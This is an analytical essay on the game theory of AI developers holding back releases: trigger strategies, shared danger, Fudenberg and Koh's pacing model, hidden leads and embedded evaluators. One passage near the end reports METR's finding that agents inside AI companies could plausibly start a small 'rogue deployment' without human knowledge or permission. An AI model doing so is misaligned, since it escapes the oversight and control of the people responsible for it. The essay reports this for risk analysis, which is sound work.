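B can deter A without punishing it forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, A loses 6.84 over two cycles in which both release, which is more than the 6 it gained. At 0.7, three cycles are enough. A limited punishment is easier to believe because B also loses less by carrying it out.

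Firms sometimes punish rivals more harshly than ordinary competition would. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a targeted company. AI developers could similarly cut prices alongside a release, but a punishment that costs them money makes sense only if it serves a long-term purpose.

The threat becomes harder to believe if B's release would also endanger B. Suppose A has already released, and B's release would add a danger that lowers each one's payoff by 3. Each would then get 3 if B released, which B still prefers to the 2 it would get by waiting. The extra danger strengthens deterrence in this case because A has more to lose, and the threshold falls to 0.46.

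If the danger costs each of them 5 instead, both earn 1 when both release. B would now rather keep waiting and earn 2, so A may expect to release without any response. B might still retaliate for one cycle if it believed that both would then return to waiting. At a discount factor of 0.9, retaliating would be worth 91 to B, compared with 20 if it stays passive and A keeps releasing. The prospect of retaliation would also deter A, which would get 97.9 from releasing and 100 from waiting. But both developers would have to understand B's dangerous release as a way of restoring restraint, not as the start of a race.

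This problem doesn't arise in Abraham and colleagues' model, because a second country adds no danger by accelerating. So whether retaliation is credible depends on the danger the second release adds, not on the total danger.

### What people do in repeated games

Experimenters can't ask people to play forever, so they let chance decide after each round whether there will be another. A three-in-four chance of another round has the same effect on expected earnings as a discount factor of 0.75. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó used this method to study the prisoner's dilemma and compared the results with those from games of fixed length. The prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour, and the size of the effect closely followed the theory.

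In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience if no equilibrium could support it. In a later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), they combined data from many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that players were more likely to cooperate when an equilibrium could support it.

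These findings make the 0.6 threshold a useful test for ruling restraint out. Passing it is weaker evidence that developers will wait, because each may doubt that the other is following the trigger strategy. Suppose A thinks that B will either follow that strategy or release in every cycle. If A waits and B releases, A earns only 2 in the first cycle. The further the discount factor is above the threshold, the less confidence A needs in B before waiting is the better choice. A must be 74% sure that B is following the trigger strategy at a discount factor of 0.65, about 50% sure at 0.71, and only 12% sure at 0.9.

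Market experiments suggest that the number of competitors matters even more than the formulas imply. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reports experiments on markets with two, three, four and five firms. In these Cournot markets, firms choose how much to produce, and a larger total output lowers the price for everyone. Restraint means producing less than each firm would choose for its own short-term profit. There was some collusion with two firms, while markets with three tended to reach the ordinary competitive equilibrium. Markets with four or five firms were never collusive, and some came close to the output at which price equals cost.

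Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods and found that pairs of firms gradually became more collusive, as an earlier study had reported. But none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output always stayed above the competitive equilibrium.

*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews later experiments, most of which also found more collusion when there were fewer firms. In one, output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Another found collusion more often with two firms than with three, but the difference was not statistically significant among the managers who took part.

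Competition authorities hold a similar view of real markets. *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) analysed the European Commission's merger decisions and found that the Commission saw tacit collusion as rare and largely confined to two firms of roughly equal size. This is evidence of what officials believed, not a direct measure of how often firms collude.

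OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell leading models, so these results count against restraint that rests only on the threat of retaliation. They are not decisive, because a release is easier to notice than a small increase in output. AI companies can also make public statements, while many of the experiments allowed no communication. Still, anyone who expects four or five developers to keep waiting needs to explain why they would sustain restraint better than the firms in the experiments did.

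### Why copying a rival fails in a short AI race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race in which retaliation is of little use. In each round, developers choose between safe and unsafe development, so the model concerns precautions during development, not release timing. Unsafe development is cheaper and faster, but it may cause a disaster that destroys everything the developer has gained. Developers share a market benefit in every round, and whoever first completes a set number of steps wins a prize. Over time, developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

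One strategy, which resembles a gentle trigger strategy, is to play safe in the first round and then copy the rival's previous move. Against a rival that is always unsafe, a developer using this strategy plays safe only once.

In the main example of a short race, one safe round is enough for the conditional developer to lose. The prize for completing 100 steps is 10,000, while the market benefit is only 4 per round. An unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, so the conditional developer falls half a step behind in the first round. It then matches its rival's speed but never catches up, and the rival takes the whole prize. Retaliation deprives the rival of only part of the small market benefit.

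Han and colleagues find that when constant unsafe play carries a disaster risk above 33%, two developers would do better if both were safe. But safe strategies, conditional or not, tend to spread only if the risk is above 78%. Between those levels, developers drift into unsafe play although they would all earn more if all were safe. With five developers, the 78% threshold rises to 94%.

The result depends on the whole prize going to whoever is half a step ahead. In a race of a million steps with the same prize, most of the value comes from the market benefit, and the conditional strategy of copying the rival becomes effective. If nobody monitors the developers and safety costs 1 per round, the formulas of Han and colleagues show that constant safety tends to spread only when the disaster risk is above 64%, while the threshold for the conditional strategy is 25%. Ordinary releases, with leads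 that last weeks, look more like the long race, but a release that a developer expects to decide the contest looks more like the short one.

Other kinds of retaliation can work even in a short race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) analyses a race in which safe developers can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to collaborate with it. If this stops the rival completely, the strategy succeeds at any disaster risk above 33%, even when the punisher has to stop too. It works because it removes the unsafe developer's lead, which copying its behaviour does not do. Releasing a model in response to a rival's release can remove that lead only if the rival's new customers are willing to switch again.

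## Adding a danger that all developers share

The running example has so far included only ordinary profits. Suppose any release also endangers both developers, for instance by risking an accident after which a government closes the whole industry. The expected cost to each developer is 7, whether one or both release. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting together in every cycle is worth 100 to each developer, so a 7% chance of losing the business for good would cost each about 7.

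| Any release costs both 7 | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | −5, 9 |
| **A releases** | 9, −5 | −1, −1 |

The shared danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If B waits, A earns 10 by waiting and only 9 by releasing, so waiting together is now an equilibrium. If B releases, A loses 1 by releasing and 5 by waiting, so releasing together is still an equilibrium.

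Let *p* be the chance that B waits. A's expected payoff from waiting is 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 15*p* − 5. Its expected payoff from releasing is 9*p* − (1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 1. The two are equal when *p* is 0.8, so in a single cycle A should wait only if it thinks B is at least 80% likely to wait.

The threshold is high because A gains only 1 by waiting with B but loses 4 by waiting alone. A greater danger lowers the threshold. If any release reduces each developer's payoff by *c*, and *c* is more than 6, A should wait when *p* is at least 4/(*c* − 2). The threshold is one half when *c* is 10 and one fifth when *c* is 22. It never reaches zero, because if B releases, A faces the danger anyway and gets 4 more by releasing too.

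A danger too small to end the dilemma still makes restraint easier to sustain over repeated cycles. If any release in a cycle lowers every developer's payoff by 3, a lone releaser gets 13 at first and 3 in every later cycle, and the discount factor needed for waiting falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

### Whether a second release adds to the danger

These figures assume that the second release adds nothing to the danger. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) uses a game about self-improving AI to show why this assumption matters. An actor that goes ahead gains 1 and imposes an expected loss of *r* on everyone. If two actors' dangers add up and *r* is 0.75, each gains 0.25 by going ahead whatever the other does, but if both go ahead, each loses 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Once *r* exceeds 1, neither actor wants to go ahead. If the second actor adds no danger, the game becomes a stag hunt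 when *r* exceeds 1. The paper suggests that the truth probably lies between the two cases.

In the running example, joint release stops being an equilibrium if the second release lowers each developer's payoff by more than 4, in addition to the 7 lost from the first release.

How much risk a second release adds depends on the kind of danger. If the harm comes from a new capability reaching the public, a second model with the same capability may add little. If each model could fail in its own way, the total risk is nearly the sum of the separate risks. For example, two independent 7% chances of disaster give about a 13.5% chance of at least one.

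Waiting is also more attractive if it protects the developer that waits. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a disaster ruins only a developer that took the risk. If developers must choose between always playing safe and always playing unsafe, unsafe play is the only equilibrium when the disaster risk is below 51.5%. Both are equilibria between 51.5% and 92.1%, and only safe play is an equilibrium above that. In the running example, a fully shared danger has no risk level above which waiting is the only equilibrium, because a developer that waits alone suffers the disaster too.

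### A race against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model a danger that depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold. Each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The threshold represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, and it advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Firms are "pacing" when they advance together along the threshold and "racing" when they develop at full speed.

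Disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster occurs at a rate called the hazard, which stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold. Even during a pause, the existing technology stays dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Before that, each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. Profit is exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability), with α greater than β. The basic model treats building a capability and earning money from it as a single step, so it describes release timing best if "capability" means what a firm has put on the market.

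Because the hazard changes during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same to the firms. If *r* is the interest rate, racing forever is worth 1/(*r* − α + β + effective hazard) per unit of current profit, and pacing forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

Two cutoffs divide the possible values of the effective hazard into three regions. Racing together makes profits grow faster than pacing together by (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is the first cutoff. If the effective hazard is below it, both firms prefer the race, and pacing cannot last. If a firm's rival will race in any case, racing instead of pacing adds (1 − *g*)α to the growth of the firm's profit, because the rival does the same damage either way. This is the second, higher cutoff. If the effective hazard is above it, a firm with a lead would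 rather slow down for a while even against a rival that never slows, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

In the paper's main example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the interest rate is 3, so pacing together is worth 0.4 and racing together about 0.345. Both firms would be better off pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium, as joint release is in the stag hunt.

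Below the lower cutoff, each firm does better when both race than when both pace, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma and tacit restraint can't help them. At an effective hazard of 0.4, for example, racing is worth 0.417 to each firm and pacing is worth 0.4. A race that never stops eventually ends in disaster, but the firms accept this because they count only their own lost profits and heavily discount the distant ones.

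In the model, when both firms want to pace themselves, neither is tempted to cheat, because each sees and matches the other's speed immediately. The temptation arises if one firm can build capability without the other seeing it before deployment.

### What slowing alone achieves

Suppose the leader in the main example is on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, having given up its lead for a short period of safety. In that case, slowing earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately.

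The leader therefore loses about 1.5%. If the rival instead joins it in pacing after catching up, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. So if the leader is unsure which kind of rival it faces, slowing down is worthwhile when the chance that the rival will join is above about 17%.

The running example gives a similar answer. Suppose both developers are releasing in every cycle and losing 1 each time. If A waits for one cycle, it gives up 4. If B responds by waiting from then on, both get 10 per cycle instead of −1, a gain worth 99 to A at a discount factor of 0.9. A single attempt is therefore worthwhile if the chance that B will follow is above about 4%. The 80% threshold is much higher because it is calculated over only one cycle, in which A's example has no time to influence B. But B will follow A's example only if it recognises that A is waiting by choice, and it may think that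 A's model isn't ready.

A firm that slows down on its own reduces the danger only if it is ahead. If it is level with its rival or behind, the rival still determines how far capability exceeds safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower that slows down can even increase the danger, because the leader then has to wait longer for it to catch up and has less reason to slow down.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates a similar race between two countries. If the danger ends for everyone once the first country gets through it, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80% when both race at full speed. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, lowers it to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. A joint pause can last longer, however, because after 12 months the rival would overtake a leader pausing alone. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the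 probability to 7%. But if the second country still has to go through its own dangerous period, the probability is 79% even with a 24-month joint pause.

### Trigger strategies and faster safety research

Fudenberg and Koh also ask when the threat of a permanent race can keep firms pacing. They allow more general profits but require that the hazard never exceed (1 − *g*)α, so that racing is always a sensible reply to a rival that races. Two firms that start level on the threshold can then pace forever if and only if, at every capability they would reach, each does at least as well when both pace as when both race. When this condition holds, the harshest trigger strategy sustains the pacing.

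The threat to race in response is credible because only the leading firm's capability creates danger, so a firm that races after its rival adds none as long as it stays behind. Patience still matters, since a race becomes more dangerous as it goes on and a patient firm gives later dangers more weight. But there is no extra discount-factor test like the one in the running example, because a firm that abandons restraint gains nothing before its rival responds.

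Firms can also cooperate by taking turns at risky development. They can sustain this as an equilibrium if the hazard is constant above the threshold and lies between the cutoffs, and if α exceeds the sum of the interest rate and the hazard. Both firms then earn more than they would by pacing, because each profits from a lead during its own turn.

Even fast safety progress may not solve the problem, because it has two opposing effects. It reduces what a firm gains by racing, which favours pacing, but it also keeps a racing firm closer to the threshold, where the danger is lower. As *g* approaches 1, the extra profit from racing and the extra danger shrink together, and the balance between them need not change.

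Suppose the hazard rises by 3 for each unit of distance above the threshold, while α, β and the interest rate stay at 2, 1 and 3. Racing and pacing are then both equilibria when *g* is one half, and remain so however close *g* comes to 1. If the hazard rises by more than 4 per unit, fast enough safety progress removes the racing equilibrium. Safety research therefore won't always make firms slow down, although it lowers the danger if they race.

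### What the model leaves out

The model has only two firms, and no others can enter. If a third developer kept racing and moved ahead, it would determine the danger, and the other two would gain little safety by pacing. Their restraint might then last only until they saw the third developer pass them.

In the model, developers also have no effect on the speed of safety progress. In practice, they do some of the safety research themselves. If they use a delay to do more of it, waiting is worth more than the model implies. But if they pay for the research with income from new releases, waiting could slow it down.

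In the model, both firms also know exactly where the threshold is and how fast the danger grows beyond it. Real developers have to estimate both, and may disagree. On the other hand, the model counts only the profits that firms would lose in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to others would find pacing easier to sustain.

### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that cannot restart once they stop. Danger arises only while the leading firm is advancing, so it disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they never go beyond a certain level of capability in any equilibrium. At that level, either firm would stop if the other did. Each knows that the other will see it stop and do the same, so neither has to fear stopping alone.

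Competition still leads developers to go further than they otherwise would. In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for market share, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially. If capability had no effect on market share, both firms would stop at a capability of about 1.0. With one of the paper's competition settings, the more advanced firm stops between 1.9 and 3.5.

One firm can reliably lead the other to stop in this model but not in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, probably because stopping is permanent here. A firm that can restart at any time gives its rival less reason to follow. Release delays are usually temporary, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* fits them better.

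*Racing to Ruin* also considers a firm that fears its rival may be a type that never stops. In the paper's example, the danger is severe. Stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever only about 1.2. If news of a stop takes two units of time to arrive on average, the formulas imply that both firms always race when each thinks the other is less than about 9% likely to be rational. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, the probability that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust grows. These thresholds are far below the 80% in the running example because a release there loses only slightly more than the 6 it gains.

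### Why firms may race at a loss

When both developers in the stag hunt release, each gets −1 and would have been better off if neither product existed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same outcome in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing towards AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

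More firms also make the race more dangerous in this model, because each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. Fudenberg and Koh's model can't show this effect, since it has two firms and its safety threshold moves on its own. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also conclude, according to UChicago Harris, that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may benefit. Tacit restraint offers no such commitment, so a developer that merely delays a release can expect a weaker response.

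*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can cause firms to release AI prematurely, but that firms may also delay to learn from a rival's experience. This delay looks like restraint from outside, but it depends on a rival releasing first and may end as soon as the rival's model has proved safe.

### When developers disagree about the danger

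Suppose A believes that any release lowers each developer's payoff by 7, while B believes that it lowers it by 3. B expects 13 from releasing alone and 10 from waiting together, so in a single cycle it releases regardless of what A does. If A knows this, A releases too, because it would rather lose 1 than 5. A, the more worried developer, therefore releases a model it considers too dangerous to be worth releasing.

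Repetition can restore restraint here. If A will retaliate, B needs a discount factor of only 0.3 to wait, and even a developer that sees no danger needs only 0.6. But B then waits because it fears A's response, so restraint again depends on a quick response, no foreseeable last cycle and no lasting advantage from going first.

A developer may release simply because it is unsure how much danger its rival sees. Suppose both developers put the harm at 7, but A thinks there is a 30% chance that B sees little danger and will release. A then puts the chance that B will wait at no more than 70%, which is below the 80% A needs in order to wait. If B knows about this doubt, B has a reason to release too, although both would have waited if each had known what the other believed.

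*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, derives how likely an actor must think disaster is to prefer joint restraint in a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Suppose winning safely is worth *W* and a disaster is a loss of *D*. If the chance of disaster is *q*, building alone has an expected value of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, compared with 0 if nobody builds. When others hold back, an actor therefore does better to hold back too if *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

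The essay argues that the heads of the leading companies are worried enough for this to apply to them, since Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Altman has said only that it is not zero, while Hassabis has called it non-zero and probably not negligible. Two people who agree on 10% may still choose differently. Someone who thinks a disaster would be 20 times as bad as winning is good has a threshold of about 5%, and so would hold back if the rival did. Someone who thinks it would be only five times as bad has a threshold of about 17%, and so would build. One reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that a person who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning very highly.

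Those estimates concern AI as a whole, and the danger from one release is presumably much smaller. But the gain from one release is smaller too. In the running example, a developer that counts only its own profits would prefer to wait with its rival only if it saw more than a 6% chance of losing everything. If it also counted the harm to others and put the loss from a disaster at 6,000, a chance above 0.1% would be enough. Whether a release is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt may therefore depend more on whose losses a developer counts than on how likely it thinks a disaster is.

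### Whether coordination is easy

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, challenges the common belief that AI developers could not coordinate. She points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all warned of a huge risk and are unusually powerful and capable. If they met and decided they wanted a joint pause, she doubts they would fail to win over the others they needed or work out how to check compliance. She accepts that China's leader would have to agree, but asks why nobody could reach him or offer him something he wants.

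Her case is strong in a stag hunt, because players who trust each other would not want to defect. But she is describing an explicit agreement, and under tacit restraint the developers don't meet to make one. Her argument also assumes that these men want a joint pause more than they want to win, which their warnings alone don't prove.

Amodei gave a different reason for doubt after saying in Davos that he would prefer a pause. According to Fudenberg and Koh, he added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If the companies are in a stag hunt, they need less enforcement than he suggests, but each still needs good evidence of what the others are doing. Abraham and colleagues are more pessimistic, at least about incentives between countries. In a report for RAND, they suggest that these incentives will continue to favour faster development, though they warn that their model leaves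 out much of the real race.

The harshest replies are about what happens to whoever waits alone. The LessWrong essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks any arms-control arrangement would be unstable because a few months' delay could leave a country permanently behind. It also quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that if a rival builds AGI in secret and keeps control of it, the other side can't retaliate.

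The essay answers that the harm from losing does not change which game the rivals are playing. That is correct, because the test compares building alone with joint restraint, and neither involves losing to a rival. But greater harm from losing does make waiting harder. If waiting alone in the running example gave A a loss of 25 instead of 5, joint waiting would still be an equilibrium, but A would need to be 96% sure that B would wait, instead of 80%. Aschenbrenner and Ash have therefore given a reason to demand more certainty about the rival. That reason is weaker for an ordinary release, because a developer that waits can usually catch up within weeks.

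In September 2026, five months after Grace's post, Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and the other three voiced support. Such statements can help by showing each developer that the others also see a danger. But in the stag hunt, a developer that secretly means to release gets 9 if its rival waits and −1 if its rival also releases, so it too has a reason to say it favours restraint.

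## Allowing for what rivals cannot see

Rivals see a release on the day it happens, but they mostly can't see what a developer is training or using internally. A developer can therefore build a lead while it appears to wait, and its rivals learn of the lead only when it releases.

Such a developer has not defected until it releases, but its lead makes releasing more profitable and harder for rivals to answer. Suppose A secretly builds a model that would earn it 21 per cycle instead of 16 until B catches up, which takes B three cycles. At a discount factor of 0.9, releasing is worth 100.7 to A and waiting is worth 100, so A releases. With only the higher payoff or only the slower response, A would wait.

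Restraint can hide a lead, because developers learn much of what they know about each other's models from releases. The longer they all wait, the longer a lead can grow without rivals noticing.

### How long a lag restraint can survive

The detection lag is the time between when a developer abandons restraint and when its rivals can see this and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add this lag to their model of two firms that can either race or match their pace to safety research. A firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed time *L*, and then the firm deploys it. The rival can see the capability only once it is deployed, which is also when it starts to affect profits and danger.

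Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with its rival also pacing, and races otherwise. If one firm secretly races, it builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond, where *g* is the speed of safety progress. Both firms then race at the same top speed, so the lead never shrinks.

Whether the threat of a race deters secret racing depends on the effective hazard, which summarises how dangerous a race would be. Below the lower of two cutoffs, pacing fails however short the lag, because both firms would rather race. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Between the cutoffs, if the hazard always stays below the upper one, pacing can survive only if the lag does not exceed a maximum, *L*\*.

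For an example, take the values used earlier (α = 2, β = 1, an interest rate of 3 and *g* = ½), and suppose the hazard is constant whenever the leading firm is above the safety threshold. Let *k* be 1.5 plus the hazard. Per unit of current profit, secretly racing is then worth

(1 − e^(−*kL*))/*k* + e^(−*kL*)/(*k* + 0.5)

The first term is the profit before the rival notices, and the second is the profit from the race that follows. Pacing is worth 0.4, and *L*\* is the lag at which the two options are worth the same.

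| Hazard | Both race openly | One races and its rival never notices | Longest lag pacing survives (*L*\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | about 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | about 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | unlimited |

At a hazard of 0.9, a firm would lose by racing openly but gain by racing if its rival never noticed. Secret racing is worth 0.382 with a detection lag of 0.3, so the firm paces, but 0.410 with a lag of 1, so it races. At a hazard of 1.0, racing is so dangerous that a firm gains nothing from it even if its rival never notices.

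These lags are in the model's own units of time, which can't be converted into weeks. If one unit were a year, the interest rate would be 300% a year. The example shows how quickly the tolerable lag grows with the danger, but not how long a lag real developers could tolerate.

The model also leaves out two opposing effects of unreleased AI systems. A developer can use an unreleased system to speed up its research, which makes secret progress more tempting. But an unreleased system can also be dangerous, so racing secretly is less tempting if the firm may face some of the risk before it earns anything from the new capability.

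### Breakdowns without a breach

So far we have assumed that rivals learn the truth late but exactly. Often they have only a noisy signal, which can suggest a breach when none has happened. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analyse firms that hold back output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output. A low price may mean that a firm has produced too much, or only that demand was weak.

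In their model, whenever the market price falls below a trigger price, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then go back to restraint. No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so they all know that a low price reflects weak demand. They compete anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each could produce more without being punished.

A similar problem could arise in the running example if A could secretly sell its new model to a few large customers. Suppose this would earn A 16 in a cycle, and B would see only its own sales, which also rise and fall for other reasons. B treats a sharp fall in its sales as an alarm. The chance of an alarm is 10% in a cycle when A waits and 80% when A cheats. After an alarm, both developers release for *N* cycles and then return to waiting.

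If *q* is the chance of a false alarm and the discount factor is 0.9, Green and Porter's formula makes restraint worth

60 + 4/(0.1 + 0.9*q*(1 − 0.9^*N*))

The 60 is what each developer would earn by releasing in every cycle, and the 4 is what joint waiting adds in one cycle. A would lose about 9.5 if restraint broke down for four cycles. Cheating raises the chance of a breakdown by 70 percentage points, so A's expected loss from cheating is 6.6, slightly more than the 6 it would gain. A breakdown of only three cycles would not be enough to deter A.

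Restraint can therefore hold, but the developers spend about 29% of cycles in breakdowns even though neither has cheated, which reduces the value of restraint from 100 to 90.5. If the alarm caught only 40% of real breaches, even a permanent breakdown would not deter A from cheating.

Green and Porter's theory does not apply to ordinary releases. It assumes imperfect information, which they note doesn't fit industries where transactions are few and publicly announced, as major model releases are. That assumption fits secret sales and hidden progress better, but even there, AI lacks other features they assume, such as a stable industry and identical products.

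They also think firms would probably need an explicit agreement to coordinate on such a complicated plan, though a tacit one is logically possible. AI developers who had never discussed a plan might disagree about whether an alarm had sounded or how long the breakdown should last, so one might return to waiting while another was still releasing.

### The railway cartel

The best-known test of this theory uses the Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel of American railways that controlled rail traffic between Chicago and the East Coast in the 1880s. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) used weekly data on the cartel's grain shipments from 1880 to 1886 to test whether pricing had switched between collusion and ordinary competition. He rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and cost alone explained the price movements.

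In his lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition*, the economist Glenn Ellison reports that Porter's study had 328 weekly observations and that about 28% of the weeks fell in price wars. Prices were substantially higher in the cooperative periods. The cartel collected detailed figures on each railway's shipments, but the official prices would not have shown secret discounts.

Green and Porter give an example with parameters close to Porter's estimates. Each week of cooperation has a 2.5% chance of setting off a price war, which then lasts ten weeks. At that rate, the railways would have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of the time at war, somewhat less than the 28%.

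This pattern fits the theory but does not show that the railways never cheated. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) re-examined the data and found some support for Green and Porter. Price wars were more likely after demand had been unexpectedly low or one railway had carried an unusually large share of the traffic. But these links were only marginally significant, and the triggers were too weak to deter cheating. Ellison also found signs of some secret price cuts.

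The railway case shows that restraint can break down repeatedly and still recover. If two AI developers release in quick succession, an observer should therefore not conclude that either cheated or that restraint is over for good. Recovery may be harder for AI developers, though, because a release is harder to reverse than a price cut.

### What a noisy signal would be for AI

Rivals do pick up hints about hidden models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 interview study, mentions insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities. It also quotes a participant who expects companies to keep their strongest models and sell cheaper versions trained from them. If that participant is right, even a company's public model would be a poor guide to the models it keeps internal.

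Other possible signals include a large purchase of chips, a burst of hiring, and slower service for customers because the company needs its computers for something else. But each could have an innocent cause. A developer might move computing power to internal work to prepare a major advance in secret, or to repair a failed training run.

A long delay may mean that a developer is holding back, has a faulty model, or is building a lead. A nervous rival may assume the last of these and release early.

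### How much outsiders know about internal models

Companies use some models before the public can. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its staff used the Mythos model widely late in its development. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. If this self-reported figure is even roughly right, early access could be a large advantage.

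In the interview study, 20 researchers clearly addressed whether companies will release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, while 20% expected public release. The sample is small, and these are forecasts.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has seen more of AI companies' internal work than most outsiders. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's summary of the findings, *Progress Report* (2026), reports that where progress was easy to check, AI agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but that they were much weaker at strategic judgement.

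METR also concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. This is evidence that a model can be dangerous before its release, contrary to the assumption in Fudenberg and Koh's lag model.

A rival cannot learn from any of this how far a company's best internal model is ahead of its public one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes public knowledge of the most advanced models as limited, particularly for those that companies use only internally. A single figure for the gap would also be hard to define, because an internal model may be far ahead in programming and barely ahead in other work.

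The law does little to show rivals what models a company is using internally. Charnock and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but does not specify what they must disclose about the models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is unclear, so a company may be able to use a model internally without triggering any duties.

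Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report how their internal models score on a few tests of AI research ability, after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Ninety days would still be a long gap, because the leading public model usually keeps first place for only about seven weeks, so a rival could gain and use a substantial lead between two reports.

### What embedded evaluators would reveal

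An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such evaluators could shorten or eliminate the delay before internal progress becomes publicly known. Firms could then sustain pacing in more cases, and might themselves benefit from committing to this openness.

The most detailed arrangement so far is at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October 2026 the company gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. These evaluators should be able to learn about a strong new model long before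 its release.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of material. The objection is serious if they must find every safety problem. Checking for a hidden lead is a narrower task that mainly requires knowing how capable the best internal model is and what large training runs are under way.

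What rivals learn depends on what the evaluators publish. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. A statement about a model's general capability seems to fall outside those categories. But METR's task is to assess risks, incidents and safety practices, so it may have no reason to report how large Anthropic's lead is.

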